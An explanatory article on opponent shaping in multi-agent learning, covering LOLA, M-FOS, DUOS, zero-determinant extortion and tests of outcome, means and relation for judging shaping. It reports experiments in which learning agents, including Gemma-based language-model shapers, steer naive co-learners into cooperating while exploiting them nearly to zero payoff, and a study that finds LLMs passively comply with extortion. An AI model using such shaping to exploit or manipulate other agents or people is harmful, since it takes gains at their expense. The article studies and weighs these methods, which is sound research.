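# Telling legitimate influence on another learner from exploitation and manipulation

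## What it means to shape another learner

Opponent shaping means acting to influence what another agent learns. It is possible whenever two agents interact repeatedly and at least one of them changes its behaviour with experience. Each move then brings in a payoff now and also becomes part of the evidence from which the other agent learns. Most research on opponent shaping comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In that field, "opponent" means any other player, whether partner or rival.

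A *shaper* is an agent that chooses its actions partly for their effect on another agent's learning. The other agent is the *co-learner*, or just the learner, and its *learning rule* is the procedure by which it turns experience into changed behaviour. *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a shaper as looking for the best response to the other agent's learning algorithm, whereas an ordinary player looks for the best response to the other agent's policy, meaning its current way of choosing moves.

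Shaping can lead two learners out of a situation that is bad for both, or let one of them profit from the other's ability to learn. These two kinds of shaping are hard to tell apart by looking at the shaper's design, and a very simple game shows why.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

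| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Yet each would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 per round for each player, still less than 3.

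If the game is repeated and the players don't know which round is the last, each can make its future moves depend on the other's past ones. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one who always defects earns only 1 a round after the first, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. There are infinitely many other equilibria, including permanent mutual defection. Which one two learning agents reach depends on how they learn.

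### Why naive learners end up defecting

A *naive learner* improves its own payoff step by step while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the numbers that define the two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ for their expected payoffs. The naive learner follows its payoff gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest, with step size $\delta$:

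$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Suppose first that neither player has a memory. One cooperates with probability $p$, the other with probability $q$. The first player's expected payoff is

$$V^1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4q - p - pq.$$

The slope of $V^1$ in $p$ is $-(1+q)$, which is negative for every $q$. A learner that follows this slope lowers $p$ to zero, and its partner does the same with $q$. The slope of $V^1$ in $q$ is $4-p$, which is never less than 3. Each player's payoff therefore depends more on the other's cooperation than on its own choice, and the naive update has no term for that dependence.

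Memory helps the pair cooperate only if the players already reciprocate. Suppose one player cooperates with probability $a$ after the other cooperates and $b$ after the other defects. Over a long run, the other player does better by always cooperating than by always defecting when $3(a-b) > 1+b$. Tit-for-tat, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, satisfies this easily. But if $a$ and $b$ are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the condition holds only one time in six, so early updates mostly favour defection. Once both players defect nearly all the time, they rarely encounter the situations in which they might have learned to reciprocate.

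Experimental results are consistent with the sketch. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners 50 times on a version of the game with payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3. The learners averaged −1.98, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also describes the cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard for self-interested learners to reach.

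Naive learners usually end up defecting against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they can learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves this for two independent Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. They can learn a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise defects. The proof needs particular assumptions, and in the paper's simulations the result disappears when any one of them fails.

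### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the title of their paper, that supplies the missing term. A LOLA agent doesn't climb $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. It climbs $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its payoff after the other player has taken one naive step $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is the other's step size. For small steps,

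$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1.$$

The anticipated step $\Delta\theta^2$ itself depends on $\theta^1$, because what the learner finds profitable depends on how the shaper plays. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

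The middle term is the naive update again. The last term shapes the learner and is the product of two factors. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures which changes in the learner's policy would raise the shaper's payoff. The mixed second derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how a small change in the shaper's policy would change the direction of the learner's next step. Together, they move the shaper toward policies under which the learner raises the shaper's payoff by pursuing its own.

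A simple case with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates the shaping term. The shaper cooperates with probability $a$ after the learner cooperates and $b$ after it defects, the learner cooperates with a constant probability $q$, and all three probabilities start at 1/2. The naive gradient is −0.75 for both $a$ and $b$, so a naive player would cooperate less in both cases. The shaping term adds $+10.5\eta$ for $a$ and $-14\eta$ for $b$. Once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.07, the shaper starts to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which moves it toward tit-for-tat.

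Now suppose it succeeds, so that $a=1$, $b=0$ and $q=1$, and both players earn 3. Here the naive gradient for $a$ is −2 and the shaping term is only $+2\eta$. For any $\eta$ below 1, the same update that led the pair toward cooperation now makes the shaper stop reciprocating some of the learner's cooperation, gaining at the learner's expense. The learner's own gradient still favours full cooperation as long as $a$ stays above 1/2, and near that point the shaper earns about 4 a round and the learner about 1.5.

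In the experiments with full-sized policies, two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to the score for full cooperation. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners do when paired with each other, and the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA's obvious weakness is that it assumes the other player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traced some of LOLA's failures to agents that act on the assumption that the other will give way, and restored a part of the gradient that LOLA drops. *COLA* (2022) described the same behaviour as "arrogant" and tried to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) kept the one-step look-ahead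 but penalised large changes in behaviour at each update. Research on shaping has since moved on from these methods. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) looks back on LOLA as a small-scale experiment in which learning agents rediscovered strategies that game theorists already knew, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed shaping with agents built on language models.

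### The meta-game: a whole episode as one move

One step of look-ahead is short, since a teacher or a swindler may accept losses for a long time to win the other party over. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) models this with a *meta-game*, in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The state of the meta-game consists of both players' policies from the previous episode. Between episodes, the learner updates by whatever rule it has, and the shaper picks its next policy.

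Let $\theta^1_t$ and $\theta^2_t$ be the two policies in episode $t$, $R^1$ the shaper's total payoff in an episode, $f$ the learner's learning rule, and $\pi_\omega$ the shaper's meta-policy, a neural network with parameters $\omega$. The method, M-FOS for short, solves

$$\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big],\qquad \theta^1_{t+1}\sim\pi_\omega(\cdot\mid\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),\qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t).$$

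The shaper can learn without access to $f$ or its derivatives. It tries meta-policies, observes how the learner's policy changes over about 100 episodes, and keeps those that earn high reward. In larger games, where reading the other's policy directly is impractical, a variant uses the record of past play instead.

With the same payoffs of 0 to −3, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which is better than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the payoff for mutual defection. M-FOS exploited LOLA nearly as thoroughly, averaging −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other, starting with naive learners as partners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. These agents averaged −1.01 against each other, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat.

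Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran several of these methods with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They added their own method, DUOS, whose update rule is learned through training and uses only the shaper's own payoffs and the moves it observes. The average payoffs per round, over 50 matches of 20 rounds and including the learning phase, were as follows.

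| Shaper paired with a naive learner | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, with an estimated model of the learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |

By the end of the DUOS runs, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. To check that the changing policy was responsible, Lee and colleagues replayed each run with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its high cooperation in the original runs depended on how DUOS had changed its policy along the way.

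Two M-FOS agents trained through the self-play schedule earned 2.99 each in the same game. Copies of DUOS also cooperate with each other, but this is weaker evidence about self-interest because self-play training rewards each copy with the average of both payoffs.

### By what test is shaping acceptable?

LOLA does gradient ascent on its own payoff, $V^1$, and uses the learner's payoff, $V^2$, only to predict the learner's next step. M-FOS maximises a sum of $R^1$ and has no term for the learner's payoff. Neither objective rewards helping or harming the learner, so whether the result is cooperation or exploitation depends on what the other player's learning allows. A naive learner can be led into cooperating for very little in return. Another shaper can't be led this way, or not for long, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026)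 finds that attempts at mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.

One response is to change the shaper's objective. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that M-FOS steers every opponent tested into full mutual cooperation when it maximises the average payoff of all players. This is useful to a designer who controls the shaper and is willing to give up the extra profit, but it doesn't help much in judging a shaper that pursues its own payoff, as most negotiators and firms do and as most people expect their own agents to do. Self-interest can't be what makes shaping illegitimate, because two LOLA agents that teach each other tit-for-tat would then be shaping each other illegitimately.

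So by what test is an instance of shaping acceptable? The candidates differ in what they examine.

*Tests of outcome* use payoffs to check whether the learner ended up better off than it would have been without the shaping, and whether it got a fair share of what the two gained together. They require a record of results and a baseline for comparison, but no access to the shaper's workings. The choice of baseline matters a lot. For example, a learner can easily do better than mutual defection, which yields only 1 a round.

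*Tests of means* examine whether the influence works by threatening the learner, giving it reasons, deceiving it, or taking advantage of a quirk in its learning rule. LOLA acts on the learner's next parameter update, which is far from persuasion. Other methods are closer. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shapes the other agents' beliefs, and its objective rewards neither honesty nor deception as such. One shaper could inform the learner and another mislead it, with the same payoffs, and only a test of means would distinguish them.

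*Tests of relation* concern the relationship between the two agents. One test is whether the learner would agree to the arrangement if it understood it. Another is whether the learner could shape the shaper in turn, or whether the influence runs only one way. For example, an M-FOS agent facing a naive learner plans over a hundred of the learner's updates, while the learner treats the M-FOS agent as part of its environment.

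These tests can disagree about a single case, as in an example from the Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit. Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from a shared evening of their preferred composer, 1 from a shared evening of the other, and 0 if they go separately. The friend who prefers Stravinsky knows that the other learns from experience, and so chooses Stravinsky every time. The friend who prefers Bach never finds out what a shared evening of Bach is worth, and settles on Stravinsky permanently.

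The learner now gets 1 each evening instead of the 0 they would get if the friends spent it apart, but the shaper gets 2, and the two never take turns. The shaper has not lied, but has made sure that the learner never gets any evidence in favor of Bach. The method works only because one friend does all the learning. If both tried it, they would go to different halls every night and get nothing.

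## Extortion in the zero-determinant sense

In the concert example, the shaper gains twice as much as the learner because the payoffs happen to be 2 and 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can choose such a ratio in advance and hold the other player to it. Press and Dyson (2012) showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Researchers had studied the game for decades and generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

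Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and let $s_E$ and $s_L$ be the long-run average payoffs per round of the extortioner and the learner. An extortion strategy with *extortion factor* $\chi > 1$ enforces

$$s_E - 1 = \chi\,(s_L - 1)$$

whatever the learner does. Mutual defection pays 1, so each side of the equation is a gain over mutual defection. At $\chi = 3$, the extortioner gains three units for each unit the learner gains.

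A lopsided result doesn't by itself show that a player uses an extortionate strategy. An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense gets the same ratio of gains over the mutual-defection payoff against every opponent. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS gained 2.88 over that payoff and the naive learner 0.08, a ratio of 36, but that ratio comes from only one pairing.

Extortion strategies belong to the larger family of *zero-determinant* (ZD) strategies, each of which enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. (The name comes from Press and Dyson, who wrote the payoffs as determinants and looked for strategies that make a determinant zero.) Setting $\chi = 1$ gives equal payoffs, as tit-for-tat does. Some ZD strategies fix the other player's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3. Others are generous, and *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant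 strategies* (2013) contrasts these with extortion. Their baseline is the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, and the player who uses one bears the larger part of any shortfall from it.

### How one player can fix the ratio alone

An extortioner needs to remember only the last round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round can have gone. To see where the numbers come from, take $\chi = 3$ and give each round an *imbalance*:

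$$b = (\text{extortioner's payoff} - 1) - 3\,(\text{learner's payoff} - 1).$$

The imbalance $b$ is negative when the learner got more than the ratio allows and positive when it got less. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability $1 + b/26$ if it cooperated in the last round, and $b/26$ if it defected.

| Last round | Imbalance $b$ | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
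| Both cooperated | 2 − 3·2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 3·4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 4 + 3·1 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 |

Now let $c_n$ be the probability that the extortioner cooperates in round $n$. From each round to the next, $c_n$ changes by the expected imbalance divided by 26. Adding up these changes over $N$ rounds, all the intermediate terms cancel:

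$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[b_n] = \frac{26\,(c_N - c_0)}{N}.$$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the average imbalance lies within $26/N$ of zero. This bound is 0.026 after 1,000 rounds and keeps shrinking with more rounds. The extortion equation holds exactly when the average imbalance is zero.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this proof in general form. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner picks its moves, which explains two results that Press and Dyson prove separately. A learner can't escape the ratio by having a longer memory or by changing its strategy on every move.

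For other extortion factors, a number $\phi$ takes the place of 1/26. $\phi$ must be above 0 and at most $1/(4\chi+1)$, since a larger value would make one of the probabilities negative. It sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to each round and doesn't affect the ratio.

### What each side earns

Suppose the learner always cooperates against the $\chi = 3$ strategy. After cooperating, the extortioner defects with probability 2/13, and after defecting, it cooperates again with probability 7/26. In the long run it therefore cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It earns $(7\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 5)/11 = 41/11$, or about 3.73 a round, while the learner earns $21/11$, or about 1.91.

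If the learner always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both average payoffs fall to 1. Any other behaviour gives a pair of payoffs on the straight line between these two results. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) illustrate this in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. The game's possible payoff pairs fill a four-cornered region, and a ZD strategy restricts them to a line. The learner can only choose where on that line the pair falls.

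The *surplus* is what the two gain together over mutual defection. It equals $(1+\chi)(s_L - 1)$, so the learner's share is $1/(1+\chi)$, or a quarter at $\chi = 3$. (The section on fair division covers whether a quarter is unfair.) The surplus is also smaller than it could be, because the two get 5 between them instead of 6 each time the extortioner defects against a cooperating learner. This lowers their average total to 5.64. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, describe this loss as welfare "burnt" by extortion.

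Press and Dyson's formulas for a fully cooperating learner, $s_E = (2+13\chi)/(2+3\chi)$ and $s_L = (12+3\chi)/(2+3\chi)$, give the following.

| Extortion factor $\chi$ | Extortioner | Learner | Total | Learner's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 | 1/11 |

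Raising $\chi$ brings the extortioner diminishing returns. Going from $\chi = 3$ to $\chi = 10$ raises the extortioner's payoff by 0.40 a round and lowers the learner's by 0.60. As $\chi$ goes to infinity, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the learner's approaches 1. In that limit, the learner has no reason to cooperate.

### The payoff floor

The equation that limits the learner's gains also guarantees it a long-run average of at least 1, however badly it plays. If its average were below 1, $s_L - 1$ would be negative, and since $\chi$ is positive, $s_E - 1$ would be negative too. The two averages would then add up to less than 2. This is impossible, because the players' total in any round is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

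This guarantee is stronger than the one every player already has. Any player can get at least 1 a round by always defecting, but a learner that always cooperates gets 0 against a constant defector. Against an extortioner, even a learner that always cooperates averages more than the mutual-defection payoff in the long run. Over $N$ rounds against the $\chi = 3$ strategy above, though, a learner's expected average can fall short of 1 by up to $6.5/N$.

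The proof also depends on the payoffs. A lone defector gets $T$, two cooperators get $R$ each, two defectors get $P$ each, and a lone cooperator gets $S$. The floor holds if $2P \le S + T$, which is true here because $2 \le 5$. Mirani and McAvoy examine a prisoner's dilemma in which the condition fails, with $T=5$, $R=4$, $P=3$ and $S=0$. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 2.5, less than the 3 they would get by both defecting. In such a game the extortion line continues below the mutual-defection point, and a learner that plays badly enough can end up on that part of the line.

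Other kinds of shaping set no floor on the other learner's payoff, even with the standard payoffs. DUOS, for example, held its naive learner to 0.90. In the Coin Game, a version of the dilemma played on a grid, the shaper in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) left a naive learner at −3.35 per episode, whereas pairs of naive learners end up near zero.

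A ZD extortioner with $\chi = 5$ earns 3.94 a round, almost as much as DUOS did, while the learner gets 1.59. The comparison is rough because the DUOS figures include the learning period and the extortioner's don't. Still, a ZD extortioner can leave the learner much better off than a shaper that maximises its own payoff.

### Why a naive learner climbs towards cooperation

Two naive learners usually teach each other to defect, but a naive learner with the same update rule learns to cooperate when its opponent is a fixed extortioner.

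When $\chi = 3$ and the learner has been defecting all along, both players earn 1 per round. If the learner cooperates once, it gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, and the extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If the extortioner does cooperate and the learner has gone back to defecting, the extortioner continues to cooperate with probability 1/2 after each round. Its cooperation then lasts two rounds on average, and the learner gets 5 instead of 1 in each. The learner's expected gain is therefore $\tfrac{7}{26}\cdot 2\cdot 4 = \tfrac{28}{13}$, about 2.15, against a loss of 1. The difference, 15/13, is the slope that Press and Dyson's formula gives at this point. For other extortion factors, the slope is $15/(4\chi+1)$, so the incentive to cooperate weakens as $\chi$ grows but stays positive.

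A learner whose payoff initially rises as it cooperates more could still get stuck before reaching full cooperation. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with $\chi = 5$, varying how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy, and every run reached the maximum payoffs of 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. Chen and Zinger then proved, for payoffs with $2P < S+T < 2R$, that every path of steady improvement ends in play equivalent to full cooperation, as long as the learner doesn't stop early or slow to a halt. Against an extortioner, raising any one of the learner's four cooperation probabilities never lowers its payoff, so there is no lower peak where it could get stuck.

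*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the proof to players who value later payoffs less than earlier ones. The proof again requires $S+T > 2P$, and players must also give future payoffs enough weight. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a payoff one round later must be worth more than half as much as the same payoff now.

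In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, a defecting learner loses more from a first cooperative move than it gains back. Mirani and McAvoy ran gradient learners against 100 ZD strategies in this game, and about 15 per cent of the learners got stuck at mutual defection. Learners can also fail to reach cooperation with the standard payoffs if the fixed player uses a strategy outside the ZD family. Against one such strategy, about 61 per cent of starting points led to permanent defection and a payoff of 1.06 a round, although cooperation would have given the learner 2.57.

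The naive learner assumes that the other player is fixed, which is true of a ZD extortioner, and full cooperation is the learner's best response to a fixed extortioner. The extortioner therefore doesn't trick the learner into a mistake. But the learner can't consider whether the extortioner might be made to change.

### The ultimatum game

A learner that does consider this faces a different problem, which Press and Dyson compare to the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The extortioner's strategy corresponds to the proposal, and persistent defection corresponds to the refusal.

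At $\chi = 3$, refusing lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner gives in and moves to $\chi = 1$, an equal division, the learner gains 1.09 a round from then on. Five-sixths of a round at equal division makes up for each round of refusal, so a lengthy refusal can be worthwhile in a long relationship. But this works only if the extortioner is watching. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusal hurts both players and changes nothing.

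Once the learner always cooperates, the extortioner also has a reason to change strategy, because it could defect every time and collect 5 a round instead of 3.73, at least until the learner responds. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that extortioners must be stubborn to have lasting success. But stubbornness doesn't help against another extortioner. If each player demands three times the other's gain, the only payoffs that satisfy both demands are 1 each.

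Experiments with people fit the ultimatum reading fairly well. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between human subjects and computer players. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. Someone who knows the opponent is a program has little to gain by holding out for a better offer.

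The behaviour of language models is harder to interpret. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models in 30-round games against fixed extortionate and generous ZD strategies. Models tuned to follow instructions were reluctant to retaliate, which the paper calls "passive compliance" and regards as a vulnerability. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate payoffs, though a brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal. Compliance yields the highest payoff against a fixed extortioner, but it is a weakness if the model would comply just as readily with a constant defector, or with an extortioner that would have lowered its extortion factor if the model had resisted.

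### What the word "extortion" does not imply

Extortion ordinarily means obtaining something through threats, but a ZD extortioner sends no message and states no demand, and the learner may never discover that there is a ratio. The learner also ends up no worse off than under mutual defection, as long as the payoffs meet the condition for the floor.

The strategy requires no knowledge of how the learner learns. Someone may well choose it for its effect on a learner, which would be shaping, but the four probabilities stay the same throughout. The formula that produces them also produces tit-for-tat, at $\chi = 1$ and $\phi = 1/5$. An extortioner and a fair reciprocator thus influence the learner in the same way, by making their own cooperation depend on what happened in the last round. The section on coercive threats covers whether that dependence can amount to a threat.

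## Pareto improvement over the outcome without shaping

A ZD extortioner takes most of the surplus, yet the learner still earns more than it would under mutual defection. That suggests a simple test of outcome: shaping is acceptable if the learner does at least as well as it would have done without it. If $V^2_{\text{shaped}}$ is the learner's payoff with the shaping and $V^2_{\text{base}}$ is its payoff in the baseline, the condition is

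$$V^2_{\text{shaped}} \ge V^2_{\text{base}}.$$

A *Pareto improvement* also requires that the shaper does no worse and that at least one of the two does better. A shaper that pursues its own payoff will rarely accept a loss, so whether the outcome is a Pareto improvement usually depends on the learner's payoff.

### Four baselines

"Without the shaping" can mean several things, but most experiments replace the shaper with a second naive learner and keep everything else the same. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners end up with about 1 each per round. An extortioner with χ = 3 leaves the learner with 1.91 per round, so it passes the Pareto test against this baseline.

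Another possible baseline is the learner's position before the encounter. If both players start by choosing at random, each initially averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, which is more than the learner gets from the extortioner. Two naive learners who start there make themselves worse off by learning, so the naive outcome is a weak standard for comparison.

Another candidate baseline is what the learner would earn with a typical other partner, which depends on who else is around. It is 3 a round among tit-for-tat players and 1 among constant defectors. This baseline matters most when the shaper takes up time that the learner could have spent with someone else.

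Finally, the outcome without shaping could be one where the shaper is absent and nobody replaces it. The payoff table has no entry for a game that isn't played, and valuing it at zero is arbitrary. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, nothing done to the learner would then count as harm, because nobody can score below 0, whereas with the payoffs of 0 to −3 from the LOLA experiments, even mutual cooperation would count as harm, because it pays −1.

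| Baseline | Learner's baseline payoff | Extortioner, χ = 3 (learner gets 1.91) | DUOS (learner gets 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1 | passes | fails |
| Both players still choosing at random | 2.25 | fails | fails |
| A tit-for-tat partner | 3 | fails | fails |
| No game, valued at 0 | 0 | passes | passes |

The economist John Roemer held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation* (2001) explains, that one group exploits another if the second would be better off withdrawing from their society, the first would then be worse off, and the first dominates the second. This definition doesn't specify what the departing group takes with it. A serf might leave with his own land and labour, and a worker might leave with an equal share of all transferable wealth. The same question arises for a learner that leaves an extortioner. If it takes only its naive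 learning rule, its payoff falls back to 1, and it would have done better to stay. If it also takes the shaper's foresight and meets an equally well-equipped partner, it can expect about 3, since two M-FOS agents earn 2.99 each.

The naive outcome is the best of the four for measuring the effect of shaping, because only the shaper's foresight differs between it and the outcome with shaping. It is weak evidence of what the learner could reasonably have hoped for.

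Whether shaping counts as an improvement also depends on when one measures the payoffs. Suppose a shaper teaches by punishment and holds the learner to 0.5 a round for 100 rounds, after which both cooperate and earn 3. Compared with a steady 1 a round without shaping, the learner first loses 50 units and then gains 2 a round, so it breaks even after 25 rounds of cooperation. If one measures only the payoff at the end, this looks like a gain even if the game stops after ten of those rounds. If one instead averages over the whole path, a shaper that cooperates for a long time and then starts to exploit can look harmless, although the learner can expect low payoffs from then on. Whichever measure one uses, the baseline has to cover the same stretch of time.

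### Five games between language-model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the naive outcome and the shaped outcome in five games. All their agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model tuned to follow instructions. An agent made each move by producing a single letter, such as C or D, without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a small set of added weights.

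Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner saw the rules and the previous round's moves, and it updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred during the trial. It updated only after the trial, to maximise its total payoff across all five episodes, so it could profit from changes it had caused in the learner earlier in the trial. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained the models for 200 to 300 epochs, using five random seeds for each shaping experiment and five or ten for each baseline. The payoffs reported here come from 100 games that each pair played after training.

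| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 on average | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Their prisoner's dilemma gives a lone defector a payoff of 4 instead of 5 and keeps the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0. The shaper earned almost the maximum, which implies that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in almost none. During training, the shaper first sharply cut its initially high rate of cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly to almost zero.

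This is worse for the learner than ZD extortion. Any ZD extortioner would leave the learner at least 1 a round in the long run, because twice the mutual-defection payoff (2) is less than the sum of the two payoffs for one-sided defection (4). The extortioner itself could average at most about 3.67. The shaper exceeded that limit by pushing the learner 0.90 below the floor of 1. Unlike a fixed extortioner, which has to keep rewarding cooperation at a set rate, this shaper could reduce the reward as the learner's habits changed.

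Several checks support the result. When one of two naive learners was given a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both stayed at 1.00, so the shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. Learners ended with 0.01 a round if they began by cooperating about three-quarters of the time, and 0.07 if they began at about one-quarter. The exploitation was milder when the prompt set out the payoffs as a table, with 3.50 for the shaper and 0.53 for the learner, but the learner was still well below its baseline.

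In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Nine of the ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare. With a shaper, every pair settled on stag, and the learner earned 2.66 more per round than the average without shaping.

The modified prisoner's dilemma gives the learner its usual payoffs but raises the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Every pair then learned to cooperate. About half of the shaper's payoff of 5.88 is this added reward, but the learner's gain of 1.86 includes none of it.

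Shaping is a Pareto improvement in the two games where the shaper does best when both players cooperate. With ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the same method left the learner with almost nothing. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, which moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. On the original scale, the learner would get 4 and the shaper 0. This isn't a Pareto improvement either, because the shaper would get 1 without shaping.

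### Chicken has two defaults

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both go straight, each gets −5. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each of them only one driver swerves. Each pair of naive learners settled on one of these two equilibria, so the average payoff was 2.00 even though one learner in each pair got 3 and the other got 1.

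The shaper went straight from early in training and forced the learner to swerve, leaving it with a payoff of 1.01. The learner lost nothing if it would have swerved anyway, but about 2 a round if it would have been the one to go straight. Compared with the average, it lost 0.99. Whether the shaped outcome passes or fails therefore depends on which equilibrium the pair would have reached without shaping.

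Even the names of the moves can change the outcome without shaping. In a control experiment without a shaper, one player saw a count of outcomes and the other didn't. The player without the count averaged 1.38 a round when its moves were labeled S and G, and 3.00 in every run when they were labeled N and M. Against a shaper, it earned 1.01 with either pair of labels, so shaping lowered its payoff by 0.37 a round with S and G and by almost 2 with N and M.

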